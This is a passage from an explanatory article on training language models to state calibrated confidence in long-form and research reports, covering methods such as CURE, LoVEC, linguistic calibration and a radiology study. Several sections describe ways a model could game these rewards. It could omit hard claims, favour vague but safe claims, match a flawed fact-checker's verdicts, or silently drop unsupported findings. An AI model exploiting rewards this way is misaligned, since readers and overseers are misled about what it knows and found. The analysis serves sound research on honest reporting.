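| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The gains in accuracy are large, but confidence is still only a rough guide to which claims are true, since a false claim gets higher confidence than a true one about a third of the time. On biographies, the calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang explain that the original model scored well on calibration there because it gave uniformly low confidence to claims that were mostly wrong. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 53.2% to 80.4% on FactBench, but only 24.6% of its claims in biographies had support after the full training.

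A model can raise the share of supported claims by leaving out the difficult ones. To check for this, Liu and Wang used a fourth test set that lists the facts a response should contain. They report that CURE's recall, the share of those facts it included, stayed competitive with the original model's. Recall fell when they raised the penalty for each claim from 0.6 to 1, where even a true claim adds nothing to the reward.

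### Why the combined reward failed

Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does. About 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, and AUROC on FactBench never exceeded 0.621. They attribute this partly to most claims becoming true as training went on, so that stating high confidence for every claim nearly always scored well. They also point out that GRPO compares whole responses that make different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how well the confidences fit them.

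Their formula may have been part of the problem. With z = 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, each claim earned

z + 1 − (z − q)² − 0.6

A false claim with zero confidence therefore earned 0.4 points more than leaving it out. Without the extra 1, as in RLCR, it would have earned 0.6 less. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because when GRPO trained only the confidences, AUROC was 0.602, about the same as the 0.605 before that step. DPO raised it to 0.648.

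GRPO can train models to state confidence that matches the evidence, though. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it to train models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checker rates each sentence on the same scale, and a logarithmic rule rewards agreement between the two scores. On biographies, the trained Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 11.1%, compared with 29.5% for LUQ, a method that samples many responses and measures how well they agree.

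The results also show why calibration error alone can mislead. On WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations, the untrained model had a calibration error of 6.0%, lower than the trained model's 8.2%. But the correlation between its confidence and factual accuracy was 0.09, compared with 0.63 after training. A model that gives every sentence the same confidence can have a low calibration error if that figure matches its average accuracy, but its scores won't help a reader find the false sentences.

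Unlike CURE, this reward doesn't penalize false sentences if the model gives them low confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that response length and factual accuracy stayed about the same. A research agent trained this way might therefore keep inventing figures and mark them as doubtful, which is honest but leaves the reader to check them.

### Radiology reports

The closest test on professional reports comes from medicine. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a model that describes chest X-rays. One version gives a confidence level for the whole report, and the other gives one for each sentence. A language-model judge rates how correct the text is by comparing it with the radiologist's report. The training changes the confidence levels but not the findings.

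The calibration error fell from 0.642 to 0.106 for whole reports and from 0.438 to 0.239 for sentences. A confidence for the whole report seems easier to learn, but it doesn't show the radiologist which finding to check.

The sentence scores allow a direct test of dropping doubtful claims.

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56.0% |
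| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

Even after the strictest filter removed more than 99% of the text, about a third of the remaining sentences were unsupported. The reports' overall quality score fell from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them.

They also had three clinicians rate 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and the average rating was 0.27, up from 0.07 before training. They describe the confidence scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgment, which seems generous for a correlation that low in such a small sample.

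### Rewards for hedging in words

People usually express doubt in words, and a phrase such as "probably" has no number to compare with the outcome. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, got around this by scoring what a reader concludes from the text:

1. The model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question that the reader will have to answer.
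2. A reader sees the question and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

If a paragraph leads the reader to give the right answer a 60% chance, the reward is ln 0.6, or about −0.5. If it leads the reader to be 95% sure of a wrong answer, the right answer gets at most a 5% chance and the reward is about −3.0 or lower. During training, two small models take the reader's place.

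Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and tested it with human and simulated readers. Readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as with a model trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated. The model also expressed uncertainty when writing biographies, which were not part of this training. In one, it wrote "I estimate with 75% confidence" that an engineer had worked as a chief designer for two racing teams.

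Several later methods first train or estimate numerical confidence levels and then translate them into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on responses in which each confidence level has a matching phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite responses using a list of hedges and uses language models to estimate how confident each hedge sounds.

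*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to score its confidence in each sentence, and a second model turns the scores into hedges. The scores are mainly meant to match how consistently the model repeats a claim when it answers several times. On a scale where 1 means stated confidence matches this consistency perfectly, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.54 to 0.83, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

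However, a model can be consistently wrong, and one that invents the same blood-pressure figure every time would score well by sounding sure of it. The reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy and for calibration against the facts, which should limit this problem. Any of these methods could also work less well if the developer combines it with an ordinary judge, since many judges give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

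### Who decides whether a claim is right

RLCR compares each answer with a stored one, and the radiology model's output can be compared with the radiologist's report. An open research question has no such reference, so something like CURE's web check has to replace it. In *LoVEC*, a copy of the same model checked facts during GRPO training, using Google search results as evidence.

A proper scoring rule trains the model to predict the checker's verdict. Suppose the checker accepts an invented blood-pressure figure 80% of the time. Under the RLCR formula, the model gets the highest average reward, 0.8² = 0.64, by stating 80% confidence in that figure. It would look perfectly calibrated in the developer's tests if they used the same checker. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in judging correctness may affect the confidences a model learns.

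A checker that does its own search should accept far fewer made-up claims than a judge that sees only the report. CURE also counts a claim as false when the checker finds no support for it. This rule handles made-up figures correctly, but it would also count a genuine figure as false if the checker missed its obscure source.

The statement "I found no trial in patients over eighty" is harder to check because it describes the agent's own search, so a web search can't confirm it. Under CURE's reward, it could easily count as unsupported and lose 0.6 points. The checker would need the search log, as it would for any other claim about work the agent has done.

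### Safe claims and silent gaps

A model writing a report can choose claims that are easier to get right, unlike a model answering a fixed question. Suppose "the drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" has a 95% chance of passing the check, and a specific figure for patients over eighty has a 60% chance. On average, CURE's reward gives the vague claim 0.35 points and the specific one zero. Ten such vague claims would earn an average of 3.5 points in total, unless the relevance check rejects them.

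Band and colleagues saw some of this drift. On biographies, their model was more accurate than the one trained to be factual, even before the reinforcement learning stage. They attribute this to a larger share of correct but less precise claims. The racing engineer's biography, for example, uses "certain" for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. Their reward should discourage vagueness when the reader has a specific question, because a vague paragraph doesn't help answer it. For a research report, someone would have to write those questions, as they would a rubric.

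Dropping doubtful claims can also hide gaps in the evidence. If CURE removes an uncertain figure for patients over eighty, the finished report may not mention these patients at all. Leaving them out is better than inventing a figure, but it isn't an honest null result, because the reader can't tell that the agent looked and didn't find good evidence. A developer could easily keep the dropped claims and have the agent list them as open questions.

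### Whether readers use the stated confidence

The human readers in the study by Band and colleagues had to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. This was a sensible way to measure the text, but real readers have their own opinions. Many of the model's statements of confidence were explicit percentages, which are easier to interpret than "likely", though real readers may skip them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into the same hedge, so a phrase can be well calibrated for one reader and misleading for another.

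People did react to doubt in the trivia experiment with chatbot openings, but each answer had only one opening. Readers of a report with a hundred claims and a percentage beside each may soon stop noticing the numbers.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that people judged their hedged responses more helpful than the earlier fine-tuning method's 95% of the time. The comparison measured people's preferences, not whether they relied on the right claims. The radiology study compared the model's confidence with clinicians' ratings, but didn't test whether seeing the confidence helped clinicians catch more errors. A developer could test this by planting false claims in research reports, showing the model's confidence levels to only half the readers, and counting how many false claims each group checks.
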